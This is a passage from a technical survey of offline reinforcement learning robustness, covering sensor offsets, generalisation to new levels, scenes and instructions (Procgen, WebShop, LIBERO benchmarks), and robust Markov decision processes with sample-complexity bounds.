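- **Policy smoothing.** For each recorded state, a search finds the nearby state in which the policy would act most differently. Training then reduces that difference.
- **Value smoothing.** Training does the same for value estimates, with more weight on overestimates. If overestimates have weight 0.8 and underestimates 0.2, a nearby state valued 2 points too high adds 0.8 × 2² = 3.2 to the error, and one valued 2 points too low adds 0.8.
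- **Pessimism about nearby states.** Ten networks estimate the value of the policy's actions in altered states. The more they disagree, the lower the value that training assigns.

Pessimism is necessary because smoothing alone can give a dangerous state, such as a posture just short of a fall, a high value because it is close to a safe recorded state. When Yang and colleagues removed one term at a time on Walker2d, removing pessimism hurt performance the most and removing value smoothing hurt it the least.

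The RORL experiments used HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper with medium data and five kinds of sensor error. RORL withstood the errors better than two other methods that use several value networks, but random errors hardly affected those methods either. The damage came from errors that a search chose using the policy's own network. An attacker might produce such errors, but ordinary wear would do so only by chance.

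With accurate sensors, RORL averaged 85.7 on 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 70.2 for CQL. Yang and colleagues applied RORL's smoothing over errors of 0.001 to 0.01 for those tests, but over errors of 0.01 to 0.07 for the tests with sensor errors. The high benchmark score and the tolerance of larger errors therefore come from differently trained policies.

### Offsets that change between runs

Smoothing relies on the assumption that similar readings call for similar actions. This assumption fails when the error is large. For example, if a maze agent's position reading is one corridor too far east, the right action may be the opposite of the one it takes.

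Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) studied offsets of this kind in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*. In each run, the sensors add a fixed vector $b$ to the true state. This vector changes between runs, following real-world time series, while the physics and the reward stay the same. Their method, FORL, estimates the true state and passes it to an ordinary offline policy, which needs no retraining.

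Part of the information comes from the agent's movements, because a fixed offset cancels out of the difference between two readings:

$$o_t-o_{t-1}=(s_t+b)-(s_{t-1}+b)=s_t-s_{t-1}$$

An agent that moves three steps north and then hits a wall must be in one of the few places in the maze just south of a wall, with three free steps behind it. FORL proposes such places using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples. The model learns from the original recordings, which contain no offsets.

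FORL also uses data from earlier runs. It assumes that someone periodically measures the true offsets of those runs, for example at a scheduled recalibration. Lag-Llama, a general-purpose forecasting model, predicts the next offsets from these measurements, and subtracting the predictions from the current reading gives several guesses about the true state. For each coordinate, FORL picks the guess closest to any of the diffusion model's proposals. If the guesses are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1 and the proposals are 0.5, 3.0 and 7.9, it picks 3.1. At the start of a run, before there are movements to analyse, it uses only the forecast.

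The table gives average normalised scores over five time series.

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Simple agent, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Ant, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 75.1 |
| Ant, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Ant, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 34.6 |
| Ant, large maze, other dataset | 12.0 | 21.2 | 42.2 |
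| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 0.1 | 5.2 | 45.7 |

The gain is smallest in the kitchen, where Ada and colleagues found no clear advantage over forecasting alone for several of the time series. Using a poor forecast can also be worse than using none. With one series, the kitchen score was 18.5 without correction and 2.8 with the forecast alone.

If nobody measures past offsets, the diffusion model can work by itself. Alone, it raised scores by about 150% over no correction, and full FORL scored almost twice as high as that. In the mazes, uncorrected policies got much worse at only a quarter of the full offsets, while FORL's scores declined gradually. FORL also helped when the offset changed every 50 steps within a run.

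### Whether protection carries over

None of these offline studies prepared a policy for one of the three kinds of change (physics, motors or sensors) and then tested it on another. But there is some evidence that protection partly carries over between random and adversarial motor faults. Hopper policies that practised with random faults scored 57 under the worst faults, compared with 14 for the offline policy and 84 for policies that practised with adversarial faults.

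Protection against small sensor errors did not help with large offsets. In the large maze, Ada and colleagues found that a RORL policy scored 2.8 on average without correction, no better than an unprotected TD3+BC policy, which scored 3.0. When FORL corrected the readings, RORL scored 71.9 and TD3+BC scored 34.4. RORL may have scored higher because its smoothing is meant to handle small errors like those that remain in FORL's estimates. It may also have learned a better policy for that maze.

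The best evidence that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another comes from online learning. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which training with disturbed actions also made policies more robust to changed model parameters, such as mass. One of them introduced RARL, the method in which an adversary pushes the robot. In Zouitine and colleagues' tests on three robots with changed physics, RARL improved the worst returns but not the average ones. A push and a heavier torso can both throw a robot off balance, so learning to recover from one may help with the other.

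Smoothing is less likely to help with faulty motors. A smooth policy gives nearly the same command when its readings change slightly, but a weak motor needs a larger command. Ayabe and colleagues point out that a policy needs actions that still earn a high reward after the fault has altered them, which stable outputs do not guarantee.

Corrections for different faults might interfere with each other. FORL's diffusion model learns how a healthy body moves in response to each action. If a weak motor moves the agent less than expected, the model might estimate that the agent is next to a wall, where small movements are normal. Augmented World Models could make the reverse error and treat a sensor offset as a changed body. The offset cancels out of the observed change, but the learned model predicts the normal change from the wrong state.

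### What simulated walkers can show

Simulated walkers help isolate causes because a researcher can alter one number, repeat a run a thousand times and be sure that nothing else has changed. The search for the worst motor faults also depends on simulation. It tests Ant with 120 combinations of faults in each of 30 rounds, about 3,600 in total, and repeats each test over many runs, which would break a real robot long before the search ended.

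Nearly all the evidence on changed physics and faulty motors comes from the same few simulated robots, mostly in one physics simulator, and their main task is to move forward quickly. Results differ even among these robots. Under the worst faults, offline and online policies were about equally fragile on Hopper but differed enormously on HalfCheetah. Results from walking robots are also a weak guide to other tasks, since the best method on Lyu and colleagues' walking robots failed on the robot hand. The evidence on sensor offsets comes from mazes and robot arms, where an agent must know where things are. A running robot depends more on its posture and speed, so the same error might harm it more or less.

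The faults are simpler than real ones. Lyu and colleagues note that several changes may occur together on a real robot. A worn joint, for example, might have more friction, less range and a less accurate sensor. In Ayabe and colleagues' fine-tuning study, each faulty motor responds immediately, and its response is scaled by a constant factor. They say their method would need to be reformulated for motors that respond late or reach a torque limit. A delayed motor would also break the Markov property, because the next state would depend on earlier commands that the policy's observations do not include.

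## New levels, scenes, goals and instructions

A policy can also face an unfamiliar situation when the body, motors and sensors work as they did in the recordings. For example, a maze may have different walls, a bowl may be on the other side of the table, or the user may ask for something else, so the policy needs a different sequence of actions. Recordings of one healthy robot contain no worn motors, but they can easily include many levels, scenes or requests. The question is how much training on some of them helps a policy with the rest.

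### Unseen game levels and shopping requests

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested offline-trained policies on new levels of all 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained an agent online with PPO for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then recorded a million steps of the finished agent on those levels. They trained policies on these recordings with six methods: behavioural cloning, a transformer version of cloning that also sees earlier steps of the run, Decision Transformer, BCQ, CQL and IQL. The final test used 100 new levels.

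Plain behavior cloning did best on both the training levels and the new ones. The two transformers came close to it on the training levels but fell well behind on the new ones. PPO beat all six offline methods on both sets, so they had not mastered the levels they were trained on.

Cloning often beats offline reinforcement learning on expert recordings, because there is little left to improve. Mediratta and colleagues therefore replaced half of each dataset with recordings of a partly trained agent that earned half the expert's return. Cloning still did best on the new levels, although offline reinforcement learning usually beats it on mixed data from a single environment. Performance dropped by about the same amount from training levels to new levels for every method, which suggests that cloning led mainly because it had learned the training levels better.

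Faulty implementations of the other methods could have produced the same ranking. To check this, the researchers trained and tested every method on one level at a time. With expert data from level 40, the offline methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data from that level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games, consistent with earlier studies. The methods therefore worked when trained on a single level, but not when the data came from 200 levels at once.

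The comparison may even overstate how well the offline methods perform, because the researchers chose each method's settings by running candidate policies on the training levels and on 50 further levels. Someone with only logged data could not do this.

Their second test changed the goal but kept the dynamics the same. WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The policy receives a request, such as an easy-to-use electric foot grinder in blue for under 50 dollars, and clicks through pages to choose, customise and buy an item. The training data came from people shopping for 398 requests, and the test used 500 new ones. They tested only cloning, BCQ and CQL, because the other methods would have needed substantial changes to handle WebShop's long texts and varying sets of actions.

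Cloning again had the highest average score on both training and new requests. BCQ found a fully correct product slightly more often than cloning on the training requests, but less often on the new ones. Longer training raised scores on the training requests and lowered them on the new ones. This test included no online learner, so the finding that online learning generalizes better to new instances comes only from Procgen.

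### More levels or more recordings

Mediratta and colleagues then increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping each dataset at a million steps. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, but scores on new levels rose substantially for the three methods they plotted (cloning, BCQ and Decision Transformer). When they kept the 200 levels and increased the data from one million to ten million steps, scores rose only slightly on both training and new levels, and the gap stayed about the same.

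This is good evidence that variety matters more than volume, but the experiment changed the demonstrator as well as the levels in the recordings. For each number of levels, the researchers trained a new PPO agent on that many levels and recorded it. An agent trained on 100,000 levels may behave differently from one trained on 200, and its behaviour may be more useful to copy.

The number of levels also overstates the variety in the data at the top of the range. A million steps spread over 100,000 levels averages ten steps per level, so if a typical run takes longer than that, many of the levels never appear.

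Variety in the demonstrator's skill did not have the same effect. When the data came from a PPO agent's whole training history, including its early, unskilled runs, every method did poorly on both old and new levels, even with ten million steps.

### Why cloning might cope better

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline reinforcement learning does worse than cloning on new levels because it is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids actions the data do not support. Nearly every state on a new level is unfamiliar, so the policy may fall back on poor but familiar actions. A cloned policy has no such restriction and does whatever the demonstrator did in the most similar recorded state. They think online learning does better still because the agent gathers its own data and sees a wider range of states. They did not test these explanations directly.

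Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that records mixing several environments without labels are indistinguishable from records of a single averaged environment. Their example has one decision, three actions and two equally likely environments. The demonstrator nearly always chooses A and occasionally B in the first environment, and always chooses C in the second.

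| Action | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | True average | Average in the mixed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the records, the reward is always 1 for A and C and always 0 for B, because the demonstrator chose each action only where the table's first or second column shows that reward. A method that maximises recorded reward picks A or C, and its average reward is 0. An agent that cannot tell the environments apart does best by choosing B, which gives an average reward of 0.5.

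Wang and colleagues argue that cloning may do better in such cases because it copies the demonstrator and ignores the misleading rewards, but it hardly helps in their own example. A clone of the mixed records would choose A or C almost every time, and if the demonstrator chose B in a tenth of the first environment's records, the clone would earn 0.025. The example shows how mixed records can cause a method that relies on rewards to choose badly, but it doesn't explain why cloning succeeds. It also requires environments that look the same to the policy, whereas a Procgen image usually shows at least part of what makes a level different.

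### Even and uneven pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) prove in *Generalization in offline RL* that reducing pessimism does not necessarily help on new levels. In their setting, performance there depends on whether equivalent situations get the same pessimism.

Their example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits on the edge of a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene changes the coordinates the policy receives, but not the torques it should apply. Training uses four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test places the shoulder anywhere on the circle.

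To study pessimism separately from the algorithms that produce it, Weltevrede and colleagues specified pessimistic values themselves and trained a network to reproduce them. They then proved two theorems about a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted value:

- Suppose the pessimistic values are the same at all four positions, and the best action keeps a large enough lead over the wrong ones. Then with high probability the policy is also optimal at new positions, however far the values lie below the true ones. The required lead depends on the network, the training states, the true values and the desired probability, but not on the amount of pessimism.
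- In some problems, mild pessimism that differs between equivalent situations guarantees a suboptimal policy in new contexts, even though the policy is optimal in all the training contexts. Far stronger pessimism that respects the symmetry guarantees an optimal one.

Suppose the right torque has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of 0.5. Lowering the wrong torque's value by 10 at all four positions leaves the right torque with the higher value, and the network can learn values that do not depend on position. Lowering it by 0.1 at two positions and 0.4 at the other two also leaves the right torque with the higher value, but the network then has to learn values that vary with position, and the data do not determine how they vary between those positions.

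The researchers tested this with networks of ordinary size. The table gives average returns over 50 training runs, and the best possible return is about 1. The amount of pessimism is the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic version.

| Amount of pessimism | Even, training positions | Even, new positions | Uneven, training positions | Uneven, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
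| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Increasing pessimism improved results at new positions when the pessimism was even, probably because it widened the lead of the best action, but made them worse when it was uneven. The middle rows are the fair comparison. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uneven version also failed at the training positions there, and the theorems assume that training succeeds.

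In practice nobody writes the pessimistic values by hand. They follow data coverage, so a dataset with many runs from one position and few from another will usually produce uneven pessimism. Weltevrede and colleagues tried to correct this when training IQL on recordings from a single position. One remedy adds copies of the recordings, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, to the training data. Another trains on the original recordings but penalises the policy whenever its output for a rotated observation differs from its output for the original. These are the returns at test positions:

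| Recordings | No remedy | Rotated copies | Penalty for differing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty had its largest advantage on the weaker recordings. Results with CQL were similar.

Both remedies require knowing the symmetry beforehand, which is easy for a rotating arm but not for a shopping website. The theorems also assume that networks are infinitely wide and that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. They don't explain the Procgen results, because the offline methods there had not mastered their training levels and new levels are not rotated copies of old ones. But they do show that strong pessimism is not enough to explain poor results in new environments.

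### What a guarantee requires of the data

Wang and colleagues also prove that pessimism can be part of a method that works in new environments. Their simpler algorithm keeps the records of each environment separate, computes a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return in each one, and selects the policy with the highest average estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average return over new environments falls short of the best policy's by at most

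$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}+2\bar{u}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of environments in the data, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different policies the algorithm chooses from. The term $\bar{u}$ is the total uncertainty about the value of each action along a run of the best policy, averaged over that policy's possible runs and over the $n$ environments.

The first term shrinks only when environments are added, and quadrupling their number halves it. More recordings of the same environments reduce only the second term. This matches the Procgen experiments, where training on more levels improved performance on new levels, but training on more steps from the same levels barely helped.

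The guarantee requires every record to have a label for its environment. The environments must be independent draws from the distribution that the policy will face later, so the result doesn't cover a deployment with systematically harder levels. The records must also cover what the best policy would do in each environment, which the demonstrator may never have done. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes more than 70,000 environments, although far fewer might be enough in practice.

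Even then, the guarantee covers only average return, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail badly on some levels. The guarantee is also relative to the best single policy that acts on the current state alone. A policy with memory could do better by inferring which environment it is in.

### Practising in imagined levels

If variety matters most, a learned model might supply extra levels when nobody can record more. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven Procgen games that had been hard for offline methods. For each game, they had a million steps of expert, half-trained and random play, recorded from 200 levels. They trained a diffusion model to predict the next image from the last four images and actions, and a second network to predict rewards and the end of a run. They then trained a policy entirely inside these predictions.

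Each practice run starts from a recorded image and lasts a limited number of predicted steps. Half the time, the starting image and the length are random. The other half, the method repeats earlier starts, preferring those where the outcome was better than the policy's value estimate, since the policy probably still has something to learn from them. The preferred starts change as the policy improves. In CoinRun, for example, the method began to favour much longer runs after about four million steps.

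The table gives average returns on new levels over three training runs.

| Game | Cloning | CQL | Learned model, random starts | Learned model, preferred starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.24 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.82 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 1.89 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
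| Miner | 4.68 | 0.32 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The full method beat the best of six other offline methods in every game, by 17% to 47%. Practice in a learned model from random starts did only about as well as cloning, so most of the gain came from choosing what to practise.

Offline-trained policies still score well below the expert agents in Mediratta and colleagues' datasets, which averaged about 8.5 in Jumper and 12.5 in Miner, although the experts were playing levels they had trained on. Güzel and colleagues note that the quality of the imagined runs depends on how diverse the recordings are. Their method is also slow, taking about four days on one graphics card for each policy.

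### Robots that copy demonstrations

The most detailed recent tests of new scenes and instructions are of vision-language-action models such as GR00T N1.6, which act on camera images and a written instruction. Most of these models are imitation learners, closer to behavioural cloning than to CQL or IQL. But like offline RL policies, they learn from a fixed set of recordings and then have to act in scenes that differ from the recorded ones.

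Researchers usually test offline-trained robot policies on LIBERO, whose 40 standard tasks include putting a bowl on a stove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks are the training tasks with objects shifted by amounts too small to see. OpenVLA and π0 succeeded on over 90% of the standard tasks, but on none when the researchers moved an object more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. A third model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. These distances are rough limits for changes in object position only.

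The robot's movements suggest that the models had memorised which movement belongs to which scene. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm picked up the bottle as before.

Tolerance of reworded instructions can be misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions will tolerate any rewording but can't follow a new goal. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the instructions lowered success less than most other changes did. They then gave the model OpenVLA-OFT empty instructions, and its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell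 to nearly zero, and the robot often fetched the original object.

Some models do respond to their instructions in some tests. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting content to the instructions. At the mildest level, five of seven models kept 60% to 73% of their normal success, but OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5%, so it cannot have been ignoring the text completely. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the model, and Chen and colleagues suggest examining how it formats and processes instructions.

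*LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 test variants covering seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for three models that all succeed on more than 94% of the original tasks. The last column shows OpenVLA-OFT after Fei and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations from varied scenes.

| Change | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
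| Camera viewpoint | 14 | 2 | 56 | 93 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6 | 46 | 22 | 30 |
| Reworded instruction | 59 | 70 | 81 | 86 |
| Lighting | 85 | 69 | 93 | 95 |
| Background | 81 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Image noise | 79 | 21 | 79 | 89 |
| Object layout | 69 | 32 | 69 | 78 |
| All variants | 54 | 43 | 68 | 80 |

Of the three original models, UniVLA copes best with a new starting pose and worst with a moved camera, so a model's tolerance of one change doesn't predict its tolerance of the other. Training on varied demonstrations helped with every kind of change, as training on varied levels did in Procgen, but very unevenly. It nearly eliminated failures from changed camera viewpoints, while most unusual starting poses still caused failures. The extra demonstrations came from the same software that generated the test variants, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of change.

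Changes to object layout include both adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the object the robot has to pick up. Several models lost little performance when researchers added objects but much more when they moved the one to be picked up.

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of several single changes and pairs of changes, and success rates for pairs were consistently lower than independent effects would predict. (If one change leaves 80% of normal successes and another leaves 50%, independent effects would leave 40% when both occur.) Tests of one change at a time would therefore overestimate how well the model performs under several.

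Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly since 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds on 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, with no further training, on 80% of the *LIBERO-Plus* variants. Fei and colleagues needed 20,000 varied demonstrations to reach the same result. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. Its score with new starting poses, the hardest change to fix a year earlier, was 96.2%. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for this policy.

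New positions and goals are still much harder than new wording. In *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), a policy trained only on standard LIBERO tasks succeeded on 93% of *LIBERO-PRO* tests with reworded instructions and 72% with altered objects, but on 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports the largest improvement on moved objects and changed tasks. Averaged over the four task groups, its policy succeeded in 48% of tests with a redirected instruction, compared with about 1% for π0.5, and in 42% with swapped positions, compared with 21%.

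## Guarantees against the worst nearby environment

Tests show how a policy performs only in the environments someone has tried. A theorem could also cover untried environments by proving that the policy gets enough reward in the worst environment of a set, and so tolerates the whole set. Researchers have studied how to find such policies since the 1970s, under the name of robust Markov decision processes. The guarantees apply only within the set, and the usual ways of defining it can leave out a change as simple as a slightly heavier body.

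### The worst case, one step at a time

The uncertainty set $U$ usually contains every transition function within some distance of the nominal one, and that distance is its radius. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game. The designer picks a policy, and then an imagined adversary, often called nature, picks the environment in the set where that policy earns least. The policy's robust value is its expected return there:

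$$V^{\pi}_{U}(s)=\min_{P\in U}V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$$

Most methods assume that nature picks the worst distribution of next states separately for each state and action. This assumption, called (s,a)-rectangularity, lets an algorithm find the worst case one step at a time. The equation for the best achievable values then needs only one change, a minimum over the allowed distributions:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

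The robust Bellman operator computes the right-hand side from the current estimates. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$, fifty applications reduce it to at most about 0.5% of its original size.

Taking the minimum over nearby environments can change which action is best. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while action B always gives 8. Without an adversary, A is worth 9 and B is worth 8. If an adversary can shift up to $\rho$ of the probability to a reward of 0, A is worth $10(0.9-\rho)$ and B is worth $8(1-\rho)$ in the worst case. A loses more per unit of probability shifted because each unit comes from a reward of 10 rather than 8. Both actions are worth 4 at $\rho=0.5$, and B is better for larger $\rho$.

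This adversary works within a limit on total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several other common sets. In a contamination set, the worst outcome replaces the normal one with probability $\rho$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P_0(s')}$, compares the new probabilities $P$ with the nominal ones $P_0$. The Wasserstein distance weights the probability moved by how far it moves, which in the table is the difference in payoff.

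| Set of radius $\rho$ | Value of A | Value of B | B is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $10(0.9-\rho)$ | $8(1-\rho)$ | $\rho>0.5$ |
| Contamination | $9(1-\rho)$ | $8(1-\rho)$ | never |
| KL | falls from 9 to 0 | 8 | $\rho>0.044$ |
| Wasserstein | $9-\rho$ | $8-\rho$ | never |

The KL adversary can't harm B, because it can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible, and B has only one. It can make A's bad outcome more likely, and A's value drops to 8 once the radius reaches 0.044. A policy that is "robust with radius 0.1" would therefore choose B under KL and A under the other three. A reader can learn little from the radius without knowing which distance was used, and the right distance depends on which changes the engineer expects.

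### An adversary that can contradict itself

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action, so a runner may be heavy in one posture and light in the next, even though a real change in body mass would affect every posture. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls such uncertainty sets "quite conservative" for this reason.

Suppose a cart has to climb a slope and then push through a gate. A light cart earns 10 on the slope and 4 at the gate, and a heavy one earns 4 and 10, so either cart earns 14 in total. A rectangular adversary makes the cart heavy on the slope and light at the gate, so the route's worst case is 8. If a flat detour always earns 10, the robust method takes the detour, although the slope route would earn 4 more with either cart. The guarantee of at least 8 on the slope route is correct but too low to be useful.

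The obvious remedy is to require the worst case to use one mass for the whole run, but this links the states, which can make the problem computationally hard. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method.

The proof uses a network of towns joined by one-way roads. The agent starts at home and earns 1 each time it is there. It makes no choices, and nature sets the probability of taking each road. The only constraint linking the towns is that the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1. The return would be lowest if the agent followed a tour that visits every town exactly once before returning home, since this keeps it away for as long as possible. With four towns and $\gamma=0.9$, such a tour gives a return of $1/(1-0.9^4)\approx 2.91$.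 If no such tour exists, the worst return is higher. Computing the worst return therefore reveals whether the tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

Some linked sets in which a few shared factors drive many transitions can still be solved step by step, although *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that existing models of this kind need rewards that do not depend on the next state. If a linked set contains only a few environments, one can also evaluate a given policy in each of them.

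Finding the best policy is harder, because it may need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one possible environment the first action always leads to a reward, and in the other the second one does. The best policy without memory picks at random and has a worst-case return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy that picks at random once, then uses the result to choose the right action from then on, gets 4.29. The robust Bellman equation only produces policies that depend on the current state, so solving it can't give this better policy.

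### What the recordings must contain

An offline algorithm has to estimate the nominal transition function from the recordings. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Shi and Chi (2022) work out how much data this takes for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their algorithm counts how often each action led to each next state, puts a KL set around the resulting frequencies and applies the robust Bellman operator. It also subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer records.

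The amount of data needed depends on a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\max_{s,a,\;P\in U}\frac{\min\{d^{*}_{P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{b}(s,a)}$$

$S$ is the number of states, $d^{b}(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which action $a$ was taken in state $s$, and $d^{*}_{P}(s,a)$ is how often the best robust policy would do the same in environment $P$. The maximum is over all environments in the set. The data must therefore include the situations that the best robust policy would meet in the changed environments, even though the data come only from the nominal one.

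Suppose there are 100 states, and in the worst environment the policy spends 5% of its time in a stooped posture. If that posture and the right action make up 1% of the data, they contribute a ratio of 1. If they make up 0.01%, the ratio is 100, and the algorithm may need 100 times as much data. If they never appear, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. Earlier results also required the data to cover actions that the best robust policy would never take, but this guarantee does not.

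Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of recorded transitions that suffices for a robust value within $\epsilon$ of the best is

$$\frac{S\,C}{P_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\rho^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero probability of any next state under the best robust policy. With 100 states, $C=1$, $P_{\min}=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$, a radius of 0.1 and $\epsilon=1$ (a tenth of the highest possible return), this is about two billion. D4RL's datasets for the runner typically have a million steps, and the runner has infinitely many states. The figure is only an order of magnitude, and far fewer transitions may be enough in practice. For small radii, Shi and Chi also prove that no algorithm can get by with less than roughly $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, so robust learning is then at least as hard as ordinary offline learning.

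The factor $1/\rho^2$ is odd because it makes the bound grow as the radius shrinks, even though a radius of zero is just the ordinary problem. Some bounds for learners that can query a simulator in any state with any action do not contain this factor. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove the tightest of these in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. If the radius is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the smallest nonzero transition probability, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. They also cite an earlier result for total variation sets, where robust learning with a large radius needs fewer samples than ordinary learning. An offline learner has no such simulator, so these results don't remove the need for coverage.

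A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to count. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, instead describe each state and action with $d$ known features. The next state comes from a mixture of $d$ distributions, weighted by the features of the current state and action. Each distribution can change separately by up to $\rho$ in total variation, but the weights stay fixed.

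With runs of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs about $C d^2H^4/\epsilon^2$ recorded runs, where $C$ now measures how well the data cover the features that the best robust policy would use in any environment of the set. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, about $dH^4/(\kappa\epsilon^2)$ runs are enough, where $\kappa$ measures coverage in the worst-covered direction and is at most $1/d$. The number of states no longer matters, but with 10 features, 100 steps, $C=1$ and an error of 10 out of a possible 100, the first formula still gives 100 million runs. The method also requires features that make the mixture exact for both the normal robot and the changed one.

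### Pessimism as a worst case over sampling error

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can use the same mathematics. In *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023) put a total variation set around the recorded frequencies for each state and action. With $A$ actions and $N(s,a)$ records of action $a$ in state $s$, its radius is

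$$\rho(s,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{8\,N(s,a)}}\right\}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, these sets contain the environment that produced the data. The policy with the best worst case over them therefore has a guaranteed return in that environment. The method can also be written as a penalty. If $\hat P$ stands for the recorded frequencies and $V$ for the values of the next states, the robust update equals the ordinary one minus

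$$b(s,a)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V]-\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\Big).$$

The penalty is large where records are scarce, so this is pessimism, derived from a worst case instead of added by hand.

The two uses differ in what happens as the data grow. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.44 after 100 records of an action, 0.04 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million. With unlimited data, only the environment that produced the recordings remains in the set. This is right for sampling error but not for changes in the environment, because recording more runs with a healthy joint doesn't make a worn joint less likely.

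A pessimistic policy may still tolerate some environment changes while the radius is large. But the radius is largest where data are scarce, which may not be where the environment changes. Shi and Chi's algorithm uses a fixed radius to handle environment changes and a separate penalty, which shrinks as the amount of data grows, to handle sampling error.

Wang, Xiong and Zou also found that a set of environments can be larger than necessary even when it only has to account for sampling error. They replaced it with a smaller set that does not always contain the true environment, and still proved that the policy does well in the true environment. This reduced the amount of data their proof requires by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 in the example with 20 states and $\gamma=0.9$.

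### DROCO, a robust method for mixed recordings

Qiao and colleagues developed a method for robots that may change after training. It grew out of the experiment described earlier, in which they trained a policy on data from a standard hopper and one with restricted joints, using IGDF, which selects useful records from a mismatched dataset. They then changed the joints, and the table shows how much of its normal score the policy lost.

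| Change to the joints | All the standard hopper's data | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17.9% | 56.2% |
| Medium | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Hard | 72.4% | 86.5% |

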